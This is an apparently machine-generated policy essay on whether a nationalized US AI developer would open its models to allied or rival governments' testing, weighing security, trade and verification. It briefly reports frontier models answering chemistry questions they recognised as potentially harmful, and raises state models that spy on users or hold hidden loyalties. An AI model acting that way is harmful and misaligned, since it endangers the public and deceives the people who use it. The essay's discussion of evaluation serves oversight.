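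Two former officials told the news agency that staff were reporting informally to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and increase its budget, which is only $10 million a year.

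The centre still does some work with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale published these results itself, so their release is not evidence that the centre may publish its own again.

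### What the changes mean for foreign testers

None of these steps nationalized a developer, because they did not give the White House the power to bring in foreign evaluators against a company's wishes. But they changed who would handle a British request. In 2024, two civilian institutes ran the joint tests and published their results. Analysts told Hindustan Times that security agencies would be unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public and other researchers.

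The centre was also never meant to lead tests of classified models. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, it assigned the centre to lead unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. If the US built a classified model, the British would probably have to deal with an intelligence or defence agency instead.

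A shift towards the security agencies could give a handful of allies more private access, though it could also produce fewer public reports. American intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets with their British counterparts for decades under rules that both sides know, while a commerce official has little experience of this and more reason to think about exports. Forethought chose Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as founding members partly because they already have such arrangements with the US. But the September request came from the White House's own cyber office, so it is too early to say that closer ties to security officials favour the British.

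### Models that states have built

Public institutes or publicly funded programmes produced Abu Dhabi's Falcon, Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION. Anthropic has also made versions of Claude for American national security agencies. Whether a foreign government tested any of these models before release remains to be checked, so they aren't yet evidence either way.

Even a clear case of foreign testing before release would be a weak precedent if the model was open-weight, as Falcon, Apertus and SEA-LION are, because the tester would have seen only what everyone could download soon afterwards. These three models were also less capable than the best closed models of their time, and a government has little to fear from showing an ally a model that cannot do anything new.

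A foreign test of a model built only for American agencies would be much more informative than a test of a publicly released one, because the public never gets the agencies' model and its owner has real secrets to protect. But because Anthropic is a private company, such a test would show what the US government allows, but not how it would treat a developer it owned.

### The case against access

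The arguments about access to a nationalized developer's models are mostly inferences from governments' incentives and past behaviour. A test score is more sensitive when the model is secret. A foreign tester who evaluates a company's model three weeks before launch learns what it can do three weeks before the public, whereas the score of a model kept for a government's intelligence agencies and military stays valuable for as long as the model is secret. In *AI 2027*, the officials who first see a powerful new model are most interested in its use in cyberwarfare.

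Even an ally that uses the results in good faith could get flaws fixed that the host wants to exploit. If the ally reports a flaw in a common type of server, the manufacturer will send the repair to customers everywhere, including the countries the host wanted to spy on. The host might therefore refuse access, leaving its ally exposed so that those countries stay exposed too. This would be a bad reason to refuse, because it could put the host's and the ally's own hospitals at risk, but intelligence agencies have long had to choose between using a flaw and fixing it.

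Leaks are another danger, and an American security official would remember both Klaus Fuchs and the British accident of July 2026. But this argument depends on the American developer being more secure than the foreign evaluators. In *AI 2027*, China steals the model directly from the American company, without any allied tester being involved.

Nationalization would also take the decision away from companies that have their own reasons to grant access. Private developers decide separately. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026, the institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If one state project built every American frontier model, a single refusal would cover them all, and no competitor could win goodwill by being more open.

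Dealing with a government instead of a company would also have some advantages. A government could order a reluctant developer to cooperate. It could sign an agreement that lasts for years, as the US did with Britain in 1958, whereas a company can provide access only as long as its government allows it.

A government may also fear embarrassment. When British testers find a flaw in a private American model, American officials can blame the company. If the state owns the model, a minister has to answer for the flaw, and may already have told the public that the model was safe. The host's own testers would be under pressure to agree with the minister. This would make a foreign test especially valuable to everyone else, but the minister would have to approve it.

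### The case for access

Allies who cannot see a powerful model may assume the worst about it, and they could respond with threats. Forethought lists some that other countries could make if the US built AGI alone, such as withholding chip-making equipment, closing their markets to American AI or starting a joint project of their own. It admits that many of these look unlikely today. The Netherlands and Japan would lose a great deal of business by carrying them out, and Britain has less to threaten with. But the threats would become more believable if governments thought that one country was about to gain overwhelming power.

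Letting allies test a model is an easy way to reassure them, provided they believe it is the real one. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the American government gives its allies access, which makes them angrier when they learn what they were not shown. A government that wants to reassure its allies would have to offer a recent model and some way for them to verify it.

Good testers are also scarce. British evaluators have found flaws in American models that the American centre, CAISI, did not report, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. A rich government could partly solve this problem by hiring. The shortage at CAISI is largely a political choice, because ten million dollars a year is a tiny amount compared with the cost of any national AI project.

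Paying for new American testers would not easily secure independence, because they would answer to the same leaders as the people who built the model. British testers would not, and they might also make different mistakes from the Americans, as the conflicting rankings of o1 in 2024 suggest.

A host government might want something in return for access, and an ally could offer access to its own models, warnings about attacks, or its evaluation findings. DeepMind is in London but belongs to Google, so the British government has no frontier model to trade. Its best offer is its testers' work and its intelligence agencies' knowledge. Having something valuable does not guarantee a fair exchange. In 1948 Britain had uranium that the Americans needed and still made a poor bargain.

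Foreign sales may be a government's strongest reason to open its own developer's models to foreign evaluators. Buyers abroad would have good grounds to suspect that a state-owned developer's model was spying on them or had hidden loyalties. A test by their own government would help to sell the model, and the European Commission could demand an evaluation once it was on the European market. This reason would not apply if the developer existed mainly to serve the army. Forethought expects that a single project would in any case offer the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because the project would have no competitors to keep up with.

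### Four situations

The weight of these arguments depends on who is asking for access and what the host plans to do with the model. The table gives a rough judgement for each combination.

| Evaluator | Commercial model | Classified model |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | Likely, after a domestic head start | Possible for a narrow purpose, under a formal agreement |
| Rival | Unlikely before release, much easier afterwards | Very unlikely outside an arms control deal |

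**An ally and a commercial model.** The host gives up little here, because the public will soon see what the model can do. It gains expert testing and trust in an important market. The British tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are encouraging examples, although OpenAI is private and chose to cooperate. For a nationalized developer to do the same, three things would probably have to be true:

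- The government wants to sell the model in the ally's country, or at least wants the ally to use it.
- Its own agencies finish their first tests early enough to leave the ally a few weeks before launch.
- The ally accepts the host's security rules, including live monitoring of dangerous tests.

The host would probably let its ally query the model remotely, perhaps with the filters off. Access to a helpful-only model is less certain, because that model may be close to the version the host keeps for its own agencies. The host could also sell a weakened model and let its ally test it thoroughly. The results would be useful to hospitals and banks that buy the model, but would reveal little about what the host's own hackers could do with the stronger version.

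The host government would need a specific reason to let an ally examine a classified model. The most likely reason is that the two countries plan to use the model together, for instance to defend shared military networks. British commanders could hardly rely on an American system that nobody in Britain had examined. Another possible reason is that the ally helped pay for the model and has a vote, as in Forethought's proposal.

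The terms would probably resemble those of the US-British nuclear agreement of 1958, under which each side decides for itself what to share. The tests would probably take place on the host's premises, and the results would stay secret. An ally without such an agreement would more likely get a briefing or time with an older model.

A secret test would also do less good than a public one. It could help the ally's armed forces and perhaps its most important networks. But the ally could not warn its companies about a new danger without revealing what the host's model could do. Parliament and the public might never learn about the test, in which case they could not ask what the government had done about the results.

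Once a commercial model is released, a rival government can usually buy access to it or, if the weights are public, download it. Earlier access would give the rival only a short head start, but the developer's government would worry that the rival might use it to copy the model or plan attacks. The rival could offer access to its market in exchange. If China required its own experts to test an American model before it could be sold there, a state-owned American developer might agree to a test shortly before the Chinese launch, with a limit on the number of queries. The US government would first have to value the Chinese market more than keeping the technology away from China, and its export controls suggest that it does not.

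In November 2026 the US treasury secretary spoke of exchanging methods for testing models with China. This is a sensible first step because neither side has to show the other a model. It could also lead to each country running the other's published tests on its own models and reporting the scores, though neither would have much reason to believe the other's results.

For a government to open a classified model to a rival, both governments would have to fear an unchecked race more than exposing their secrets. Each would also have to open something comparable, since neither would accept one-sided inspection. The test would need to measure something narrow, such as whether a model had exceeded an agreed limit. The Americans and Soviets did something similar in 1988, when they measured little more than the size of a nuclear explosion.

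Even then, testing the model would be a poor way to check an agreement, because the host could keep a stronger one elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the US, propose an agreement led by the US and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. A limit on training applies to activity in data centres, which are hard to hide and use a great deal of electricity. A rival worried about secret models would therefore learn more from inspecting the host's computers than from testing the model the host provided.
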